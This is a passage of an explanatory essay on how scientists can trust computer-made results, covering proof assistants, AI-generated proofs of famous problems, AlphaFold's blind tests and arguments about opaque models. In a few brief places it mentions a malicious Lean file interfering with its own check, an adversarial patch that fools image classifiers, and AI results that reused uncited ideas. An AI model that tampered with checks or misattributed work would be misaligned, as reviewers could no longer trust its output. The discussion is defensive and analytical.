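They did much of the first part by hand, over hundreds of pages. The second part needed the computer to work through the ways of colouring the ring of regions around each cluster. The largest rings they used had 14 regions, and a ring of that size has 199,291 colourings, counting those that differ only by swapping colours as one. A reader could follow the method and study the program, but could not repeat its work. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof but soon gave up, finding it easier to write their own. Their proof uses 633 clusters and also needs a computer.

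### Is a computer's result an experiment?

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that the theorem had changed what mathematicians count as a proof. A traditional proof convinces them because they can survey it, checking each step for themselves. Nobody can survey the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians believe the result because a machine produced it, and they trust the machine because of what they know about engineering and the program. Tymoczko concluded that the calculation was a kind of experiment and that their knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical.

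Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars with a brilliant mathematician named Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he only announces that he has checked a result, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. People have better grounds for relying on computers than the Martians have for relying on Simon, but those grounds are not mathematical.

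Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that human proofs also rest on empirical assumptions, since anyone who accepts a long hand calculation assumes that the person doing it was careful. Kempe's readers had assumed something similar. This seems right, but a practical difference remains, since Heawood could find Kempe's mistake by reading the proof.

The UCLA philosopher Tyler Burge gave a different answer in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He had already argued that people are entitled to accept a statement that they understand and that a source presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. His reason was that an intelligible message is normally a sign of a rational source, or of something that rational beings made. Burge extended this argument to computers. On his view, a mathematician needs her eyes to read the printout, but seeing it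 only gives her access to the result and is not part of her reason for believing it. She may therefore accept the result without investigating the machine, and may even know it a priori, meaning that her justification does not rest on experience.

On Burge's argument, the user needs no evidence that the computer is reliable before she trusts it, but she does have to respond to reasons for doubt, and with long programs there usually are some. Programmers make mistakes, and in 1976 few people had tried to reproduce this calculation. Someone could accept everything Burge says and still have wanted a second program to check the result before believing the theorem.

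### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. This arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, announced a proof in 1998 that included work by his student Samuel Ferguson.

Hales reduced a problem about infinitely many spheres to a finite one about the spheres near a given sphere. A program listed thousands of diagrams of how a sphere's neighbours might be arranged in a counterexample. For each diagram, other programs calculated an upper limit on a score related to density and showed that it was too low for a counterexample. These calculations relied on hundreds of inequalities, which a computer proved using upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors could not invalidate the results. The text was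 about 250 pages long, and the programs and data took up about three gigabytes.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave Hales's proof to twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, he reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy" and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either. The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

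These referees were experts with no evident stake in the outcome, and Hales had given them everything he had. They were excellent evaluators by most of Goldman's tests, but they still could not fully check the proof. Their 99% certainty came from a general impression of a proof that had survived their scrutiny so far, and nobody could trace the remaining 1% of doubt to a particular part of it.

### How a proof assistant works

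Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to have computers check the whole proof, including the text. He used proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written in a formal language where every step follows an explicit rule.

A small example shows what the checking involves. Suppose the system builds numbers from 0 with the symbol S, "the number after", so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. It has two rules for addition: a + 0 = a, and a + Sb = S(a + b). A formal proof that 2 + 2 = 4 goes as follows:

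SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0), by the second rule

S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0), by the second rule

SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0, by the first rule

The program compares the symbols in each line with the pattern in the rule and rejects the proof if they do not match. The check does not depend on what the symbols mean, who wrote the lines, or why.

Nobody writes a long proof this way. Users give outlines and let programs called tactics search for the small steps. Tactics are large and often have bugs, but a bug in one cannot make a false theorem pass, because a small central program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel of HOL Light, the assistant that Hales mainly used, has ten basic rules of inference, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code. In Lean, a newer system that many mathematicians use, a proof is a single large expression. The kernel works out what the expression proves and compares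 this with the author's claimed statement.

Hales and 21 colleagues finished the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 2014. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. They found and repaired mistakes in Hales's original proof, but the theorem stood. Georges Gonthier had formalised the four-colour theorem in 2005 with another proof assistant, Coq. Tymoczko might still have called both results experiments, but an expert can read a kernel of a few hundred lines and could not read the three gigabytes of programs and data in Hales's original proof.

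### What the user still takes on trust

Kernels have bugs too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, whose kernel is much larger than HOL Light's. A kernel also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced errors in his work on prime numbers to a division fault in Intel's Pentium chip. A user can reduce these risks by running the proof on different machines, through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Agreement between them is strong evidence because they are unlikely to fail in the same place.

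Connections between systems are another weak point. The Kepler proof combined results from several runs. HOL Light proved that the conjecture follows if the inequalities hold and the list of diagrams is complete. Separate runs proved the inequalities. A different assistant, Isabelle, proved that the list was complete, and people transferred that result to HOL Light by hand.

The hardest thing to check is whether the formal statement means what its author intended, because no kernel can test that. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. An author who forgets this can correctly prove a different theorem from the one she intended. If her assumptions contradict each other, she can prove anything. A person who knows the subject has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually far less work than reading the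 proof.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to whoever settles whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. Its official description of the problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would be enough. In A and B the motion always stays smooth, while in C and D, which allow the solver to apply a smooth outside force, it can break down.

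On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had produced proofs of statements C and D of the problem. In the proofs, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The theorem does not show that this can happen without an external force. About 10,000 copies of the model worked together and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first copies started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

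Anyone with a computer can run the Lean check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. They got much less from the 166-page paper that came with it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult.

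The paper and the Lean code also did not match. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). In Lemma 8.6, for example, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. The code also often assumes more about the derivatives of the functions involved, so its lemmas cover fewer cases than the printed ones. A chain of weaker lemmas can still prove the same theorem, and the kernel checks the chain in the code. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 as printed has no machine check of it. *Unit* (2026), a paper about a new proof checker, makes the general point that acceptance of a formal proof does not establish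 that it is the proof in the text.

Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that in October the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed examination. The institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution appears in a refereed publication, so it could not have confirmed this one by December 2026. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

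### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Gavin Leech, Lucca Fraser and Peli Grietzer put the share at 42%, or about 156 families, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), and added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A company representative gave a slightly different estimate, that about half the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is a guide to 103 of the families, mostly in computer science and combinatorics, with a badge for each one that has a Lean proof.

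For the rest, readers depended on OpenAI's own checks and on whichever specialists chose to look. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. That article, dated 29 November, still reports 42% formalised and three withdrawn, though it may be repeating October's figures.

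Outside examination was patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of these papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

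OpenAI had also consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as "confirmed" by this group. But the group had said that its participation did not validate the results, as Mediafax reported. A reader who saw only the Engadget article would have wrongly believed that the group had evaluated the manuscripts.

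Burge's presumption does not help much with the unformalised papers, because OpenAI warns that some of them could have problems. Another reason for caution is that the company tried roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose, for illustration, that the model really solved 300 of them and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of the 374 published results would be wrong. If every result with a Lean proof was correct, all 74 would be among the 217 or so without one, and about a third of those would be wrong. The true rate may be far lower, but nobody can estimate it from the published results alone.

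### Two more proofs in the autumn of 2026

A later case shows how a reader can accept a proof that nobody has fully understood. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Clay problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page written proof private while a committee of five outside physicists examined the result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem, published about a million lines of formal proof, and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Hales's referees had run out of energy trying to check the argument itself, but this committee could leave that to Lean and concentrate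 on the statement.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

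The communities ran the proof through Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. A Lean file can run its own code while the system processes it, so a malicious author might interfere with the check. They therefore tested an exported copy that contained the proof but none of the original code. The statement was probably the easy part to check. It takes one line: wherever the zeta function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½. Mathlib already defined the zeta function, and many people had used that definition for other purposes.

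### Checking an output and checking a tool

In both cases the checkers could not see how the model worked, but they didn't need to. Nor did they need to assume that the model was competent or the company honest. A proof that passes the kernel is no weaker because the same model failed on 3,000 other problems, whereas publishing only the successes would invalidate most other kinds of test.

A correct proof is poor evidence of the model's reliability. To judge how far to rely on the model's next unformalised argument, a scientist needs to know its error rate, which requires seeing its failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single copy of the model, but Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and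 repeat the results.

A kernel's check also does not show whether an idea is new or whose it was. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a set of results on problems that it said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who knew the literature read the paper and found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

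The main limitation of proof assistants is that they work only for claims that people can state in a formal language and settle by proof. A proof assistant can confirm that the Navier–Stokes equations break down under a certain force, but someone has to measure the water in a pipe to find out how well the equations describe it.

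## AlphaFold2 and the blind tests of protein prediction

A laboratory that has measured the shape of a protein usually waits some months before publishing it. During that time, a few people know the shape and everyone else can only predict it. Since 1994, a group of biologists has used this delay to test prediction programs. One of those programs, AlphaFold2, has since supplied predicted structures for nearly every known protein, and the scientists who use these predictions depend heavily on the test results.

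### What AlphaFold2 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, as the economists Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Scientists have determined the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins by experiment.

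A computer cannot try all of a protein's possible shapes. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of only 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes per second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

AlphaFold2, built by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), uses evidence from evolution instead. It searches databases for similar sequences in other organisms and lines them up so that corresponding positions share a column. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge in some species and a negative one in others, and position 87 always has the opposite charge. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one without a change at the other would spoil the fit. The network revises a table of estimates about every pair of positions many times, then converts it into coordinates for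 the atoms. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that held about 170,000 structures by 2020.

As with other neural networks, AlphaFold2's developers can explain its design but not how its roughly 93 million parameters combine the evidence in a particular case. They also have no theory to rely on instead because, as *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* points out, nobody knows a general principle for working out how a protein folds. AlphaFold2 may have learned something equivalent to such a principle, or only shortcuts that could fail on an unfamiliar protein.

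AlphaFold2's makers have also become harder to question. John Jumper, who led the work, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* reports that other members moved to work on DeepMind's Gemini models or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same owner.

### How the test works

Developers used to test their programs on structures that others had already published. Even careful tests like these risk biasing predictions towards the known answer, according to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*. A developer who tries ten versions of her program and keeps the one that best reproduces a known structure has used the answer, whether or not she meant to. If the program learns from examples, the answer may also be among them. Researchers call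 this data leakage. The model has information that it would not have in real use, which inflates its score.

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which John Moult and other computational biologists started in 1994, is a blind test held every two years. Participants predict protein structures without knowing the correct answers. Laboratories that have solved a structure, or expect to soon, offer it to the organisers as a target before publication. In 2024, 56 research groups from 15 countries supplied 101 targets, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). This is little trouble for the laboratories, because the Protein Data Bank (PDB) already keeps new structures confidential for up to a year while researchers publish their work.

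The organisers then release each target's amino-acid sequence. Automatic servers have about three days to return a structure, and other groups have about three weeks. A group may submit up to five predictions for a target but must say which it thinks is best, so the assessors can judge it by that choice and ignore a lucky guess among the others. In 2024, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions. The Center for CASP at the University of California, Davis, handles all the predictions, as *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* explains.

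Independent scientists assess the results. They work blindly and use standard measures, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, and see a number in place of each group's name. The organisers seem to invite them, rather than the funder or any outside body. The competing groups do not choose their assessors. The results appear in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*, and CASP puts the data on its website, so anyone can score the predictions again.

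Hiding the names works only if the assessors cannot tell from the predictions who made them. AlphaFold2 entered the 2020 round as "group 427", but its predictions were so much better than the rest that Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, guessed whose they were. This probably did no harm, since a computer calculates the main scores and the gap was too wide for an assessor's judgement to matter.

A more serious worry was that DeepMind had seen the answers. A blind test depends on the organisers and the laboratories keeping the structures secret, and outsiders cannot easily check that they did. Lupas therefore gave AlphaFold2 a protein that his own laboratory had failed to solve in ten years. Nobody had the structure, so it could not have leaked. Starting from the prediction, his team was able to interpret its old X-ray data in about half an hour.

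### Scoring a prediction

CASP's best-known measure is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one to match it as closely as possible. It then finds the percentage of residues (the amino acids in a chain) whose central carbon atom lies within a certain distance of its experimental position, as UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* describes. It does this for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the central carbons of neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart.

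Suppose a prediction puts 70% of residues within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Its score is

GDT_TS = (70 + 85 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 87.5

A prediction that puts seven-eighths of the residues within 1 Å and the rest more than 8 Å away also scores 87.5. It would be useful to a biologist studying the accurate part, but could badly mislead one studying a drug that binds to the other eighth. The score also leaves out the side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another, although drugs often bind to them.

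CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. They do not expect 100, because two experiments on the same protein give slightly different structures. Experimental structures can also contain mistakes. In 2024 an assessor compared predictions and experimental structures with the original microscope data and suggested that three of the experimental structures could be improved.

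### The rounds from 2018 to 2024

Hill and Stein write that the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016, and that the first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. These figures seem to describe only the hardest targets, proteins with no related protein of known structure to work from. In 2020 AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 across all targets. DeepMind reported a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest targets. Moult said that the problem was "in some sense" solved, and later told The Scientist, in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, that the size of the improvement was "just astonishing".

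Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022. Predictions of complexes, which are several proteins bound together, improved more. Groups that applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes correctly predicted far more of the contacts between the proteins than anyone had in 2020.

In 2024 scores for single proteins hardly changed, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 that year. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. If so, CASP can no longer distinguish good programs from slightly better ones on ordinary proteins, and the programs differ in how often they fail. The best single entrant, Yang-Server, beat AlphaFold3 largely because it had fewer poor results. For 21 proteins or parts of proteins, the best prediction scored below 90, and 18 of these came from targets with at least 500 residues.

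To track progress, the organisers take the best prediction that any group made for each target. No group made the best one every time, so a biologist who has to choose one program in advance will get somewhat less accurate predictions than the overall results suggest.

Progress on single proteins did not carry over to everything else CASP tests. In 2024 there were 42 targets made of RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds. Nearly all the predictions were poor unless someone had already solved a related structure, and the new methods were no better than older ones, most likely because the PDB contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from. Another ten targets had more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but only one prediction accurately showed a shape that nobody had seen before. Predictions of antibodies bound to the molecules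 they recognize also scored poorly in three of eight cases.

AlphaFold3's success with drug-like molecules depends on the threshold used. The drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied four sets of unpublished results, and the task was to predict how each molecule sits in its protein. Specialists usually count a prediction as a success if its average error is below 2.5 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy a chemist deciding which molecule to make next, and suggest 1 Å. AlphaFold3's median error was just over 1 Å, so slightly more than half of its predictions would fail the stricter test. It might also do worse in practice, because the proteins tested were well-known drug targets with related structures in the PDB. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another study in which accuracy fell dramatically for unfamiliar combinations of molecule and protein.

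Some of the laboratories that supplied structures judged the predictions by what they wanted to know about the protein. In *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, they call the overall performance impressive but report trouble with flexible regions, rare structural features, small molecules and biologically important contacts. A prediction can fail in all of these ways and still have a high GDT_TS, since the errors may involve only a few residues.

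The 2024 round is the latest with published results. A round held in 2026 would normally report at a meeting in December.

### AlphaFold2's confidence score

CASP shows how often a program is right, but a biologist wants to know whether it is right about her protein. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares her to someone who knows the odds of a lottery but not whether a particular ticket will win.

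AlphaFold2 helps her somewhat by giving every residue a score between 0 and 100, called pLDDT, for "predicted local distance difference test". The test measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between a residue and its neighbours. During training the developers knew the experimental structures, so they could calculate the true result and teach the network to estimate it. A pLDDT is therefore an estimate of how well that part of the prediction would score against an experimental structure. The public database of AlphaFold predictions labels scores above 90 "very high" and those below 50 "very low". A very low score often marks a stretch of the chain that has no fixed shape.

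Several studies have compared these forecasts with experimental structures that the network had not seen in training. Hill and Stein report a strong correlation. In 2024, CASP tested the forecasts in another way. One group produced about 8,040 structures for each target, and other groups tried to pick the most accurate without knowing the experimental structure. On the 24 single-protein targets where the choice made a real difference, the best independent methods typically picked a structure about 0.05 worse than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structures chosen by AlphaFold2's own score were only about 0.02 worse.

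So the tool's estimates of its own accuracy were better than the outsiders' estimates. This is unusual, but outside evaluators are still needed, because checking the tool's estimates requires experimental answers that the developer does not control. Accuracy estimates are less well developed for protein complexes.

X-ray experiments produce a map of where a protein's electrons are, and a biologist fits a structure to it. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) made a more demanding comparison by checking about 100 predictions directly against such maps. Many matched remarkably well. In the parts predicted with very high confidence, the median error was 0.6 Å, but about 10% of residues were more than 2 Å out of place. On average, a protein with 300 residues in that top band would have about 30 misplaced ones, and a user could not tell which ones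 from the confidence score. Not all of these are mistakes, because two crystals of the same protein also differ by more than 2 Å at about half as many residues.

Some errors occur because AlphaFold2 does not account for other molecules bound to the protein, chemical changes the cell makes to it, or its surroundings, any of which can alter its shape. A high-confidence prediction may be correct for the protein alone but wrong under the conditions a biologist is studying. AlphaFold3 can include some bound molecules.

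### How far biologists rely on the predictions

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* claims that most scientists who use AlphaFold take its structures at face value, and that later experiments test something else, such as whether a drug candidate works. Hill and Stein's evidence suggests that this depends on who the scientists are.

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, still do experiments. Hill and Stein found no decline in the number of structures these biologists deposited in the PDB after DeepMind released its first predictions in July 2021, but the way they work has changed. To interpret X-ray data, they usually start from the structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits. By early 2024, among those who worked this way and named their starting structure, more than half used an AlphaFold prediction when no similar protein had an experimental structure,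 compared with about 10% when one did. A badly wrong prediction will usually not fit the data, so these biologists come close to following Machery's advice to rely and verify.

Other biologists often have no such data. After the release, research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on proteins that already had one. One laboratory that studies fertilisation in zebrafish used AlphaFold to propose that three proteins on the sperm form a complex that recognises a protein on the egg. The researchers then tested this idea experimentally rather than solving the structures.

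Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a professors' group hostile to commercial AI, quotes the question as "Do you trust AlphaFold2 or other protein structure predictions enough to skip experimental validation?" About 29% answered that they never do, 42% that they usually do not, and only 6% that they do always or most of the time. The post does not include how many people answered or how Hill and Stein chose them, so the percentages are hard to generalise from.

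The post also shortens the result to say that only 6% usually or always trust AlphaFold's findings, but the question did not ask that. A biologist may think a prediction very probably right and still want an experiment before building years of work on it. Hill and Stein suggest that structural biologists may keep doing experiments partly because they are reluctant to give up work they are skilled at, and this reluctance could also affect how respondents in that field answer. Hill gives a more favourable reason in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026). He says that experiments have faults too, and that agreement between the two methods makes both more credible.

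The post also quotes the scientist John Trant, who does not use AlphaFold to generate structures because he cannot trace how it reached them. If a project goes wrong, he cannot go back and find the faulty assumption. Blind tests do not answer this complaint, because they measure how often a program fails and he wants to know why. There is dispute over whether scientists need an answer to it before they may rely on a model, and Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* uses AlphaFold2 to argue that they do not.

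### Who pays for the test

For most of its recent history CASP depended on public money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the centre at Davis $638,990 for fiscal year 2024, under a grant that ran from 2012 to 31 May 2025, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The laboratories that supply the answers spend far more. At $100,000 per protein structure, solving the 101 targets of 2024 would have cost about $10 million.

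The grant ended without a replacement. In *CASP17? Maybe not*, posted on the Rosetta@home message board in July 2025, a user passed on a news report that the NIH money had run out. The university would provide emergency support until 8 August and had told the two researchers who ran the programme that their jobs would end within weeks. The organisers had repeatedly asked NIH about the future and received no reassurance. In their overview of the 2024 round, submitted that October, they still looked forward to "the next CASP".

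It is unclear who has paid for the work since August 2025. For the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues acknowledge only the NIH grant, so there is no sign that DeepMind or any other developer paid for that test of its models. The drug companies contributed data, but they are customers for these programs and would gain nothing from a flattering result.

If a developer did fund CASP in future, CASP would be better protected from its influence than the auditors in Gujarat were from the plants that hired them. The developer would not know the correct structures in advance, because they would come from dozens of laboratories with no stake in its success. Other scientists could recalculate the scores from the public data. Some categories already have more than one group of assessors. Two separate teams assessed the RNA predictions in 2024, and a sister organisation, CAPRI, helps to assess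 complexes.

These safeguards protect the scores more than the choice of what to test. The organisers decide which targets to accept, which categories to run and which measures to emphasise. A sponsor whose model does well on single proteins could gain an advantage without falsifying anything, by persuading the organisers to drop RNA and antibodies and focus on single proteins. A public grant of about $640,000 a year, from a body with no model in the test, removes that incentive.

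## Whether relying on an opaque model requires someone who understands it

Blind tests show that AlphaFold2 is usually right about the structures of single proteins, although nobody can explain how it arrived at a particular structure. Philosophers disagree about whether such tests are enough to justify relying on it. In 2023 Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher of science at the University of Helsinki, argued that models like this break the chain of trust that collaborative science depends on. Several philosophers have replied, though they do not all reject the same step in her argument.

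### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen accepts and starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which she finds in Hardwig, Wilholt, Rolin and others. Its defenders hold that scientists need more than mere reliance to work together. Safeguards such as peer review and good record-keeping reduce the need for trust, but each depends on still more people doing their part honestly.

Her argument has four steps:

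1. Scientists who depend on work they cannot check need good grounds to trust whoever did it, and they can trust only someone who can answer for what he or she does.
2. A scientist may depend on an instrument she does not understand only if somebody she has good grounds to trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
3. Nobody can fully understand how an essentially opaque model reaches its results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.
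4. Scientists who use such models to support their claims therefore depend on them in a way that the necessary trust view does not allow.

Koskinen calls these models extremely useful and does not conclude that scientists should stop using them. Her complaint is about philosophy, where she finds the arguments for the necessary trust view too strong to ignore but cannot find an account that fits both that view and what scientists now do.

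The second premise extends Goldberg's idea that someone who relies on a device is trusting its makers. Koskinen summarizes her view as saying that an opaque instrument is acceptable "as long as" a trustworthy person understands it and takes responsibility for it. This could mean only that having such a person is one way to make an instrument acceptable. Her argument needs the stronger claim that an opaque instrument is unacceptable without such a person, and much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

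The third premise also claims more than it seems to. Humphreys defined essential opacity relative to a particular person, so a process could be opaque to a biologist and clear to somebody else. The philosopher Florian Boge and his co-author Paul Grünke therefore added a level, "fundamentally opaque", for a process whose relevant elements no one can know. Koskinen's argument needs models to be opaque in this sense, because otherwise a user could trust someone who understands the model. She has some reason to think that large networks are this opaque. None of the 99 physicists in the charm experiment understood all of it, but each part had someone who understood it. Nobody has found a way to divide a network's weights so that different people can each understand a share.

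Koskinen limits the argument to cases where the model's output is itself part of the evidence, as when an astronomer counts the galaxies that a classifier has labelled and publishes the count. She agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when a model only suggests an idea and scientists justify it by other means. Her argument therefore doesn't apply to the zebrafish researchers who tested AlphaFold's suggestion in the laboratory, or to anyone who accepts a proof because it passed Lean's kernel.

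### Choices that nobody made

Wilholt's point about the risk of error applies to instruments too. Koskinen notes that instruments can have value-laden decisions built into them, and that a user who cannot inspect an instrument has to trust whoever made those decisions. She argues that no person made some of the choices in an opaque classifier, so the user has no one to trust for them.

Suppose a laboratory uses a network to sort images of cells into cancerous and healthy. People decide how high a score counts as cancerous, and they can set up the training to penalize a missed cancer more than a false alarm. But they do not decide how the errors are spread among patients. Imagine that 90% of the cancers are in one kind of tissue, where the network misses 2% of them, and 10% are in another, where it misses 12%. Overall it misses 3%, which may be what the developers were aiming for. Nobody chose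 the difference between the tissues, and perhaps nobody knows about it. If a pathologist had written a rule that accepted six times the risk for the second group of patients, her colleagues could have asked her why.

An evaluator could discover that the network's error rate differs between tissues without understanding the network, by counting the errors for each tissue separately. The laboratory could then decide whether to accept the difference, and somebody would be answerable for that decision even though the network is opaque. But this works only for comparisons that somebody thinks to make. An evaluator who compares tissues may not think to compare samples prepared with different stains.

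### Why the scientist and the model are not one agent

Some philosophers think a person and a tool can form one "extended" agent. If so, a colleague might trust the pair even if the model itself could not be trusted. Koskinen considers three accounts of how people and their tools produce knowledge together, and argues that none solves the problem she raises.

Ronald Giere, who wrote about the Hubble Space Telescope, held that the whole system of people and equipment produces the knowledge, but that only the people are agents, since only they deserve praise or blame. This fits the necessary trust view as long as someone is responsible for understanding each piece of equipment. If nobody understands the classifier, it becomes what Koskinen calls a quasi-agent. Scientists depend on it as they would on a colleague, but it cannot be held accountable.

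Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow for extended agents, provided that the human part can respond if something goes wrong. Koskinen doubts that users of opaque models can. Tom Brown and other researchers designed a small, colourful patch that anyone can print and place in a scene to make image classifiers label the scene "toaster". It is not entirely clear why this works. A scientist would probably notice if her classifier called a seagull a toaster, but she could easily miss an equally serious error that looked less absurd.

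Andy Clark argues that people need not monitor a tool that has become part of their thinking, because they do not monitor their own memories. Koskinen replies that even Clark expects people to take care when they first adopt a tool, and that neither the scientist nor anybody she trusts understands an opaque model at any stage. Clark and David Chalmers also proposed that a tool becomes part of someone's mind only if she accepts its output more or less automatically. Researchers who look for ways to fool image classifiers do not accept the classifiers' output in this way.

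Koskinen's remaining, more general objection is that when a claim comes from an opaque model, scientists may have no reasons to give for it that others can examine. Much of a scientist's own thinking is opaque even to her, but her colleagues judge a claim by the reasons she gives, which need not resemble the thoughts that led her to it.

### Two meanings of taking responsibility

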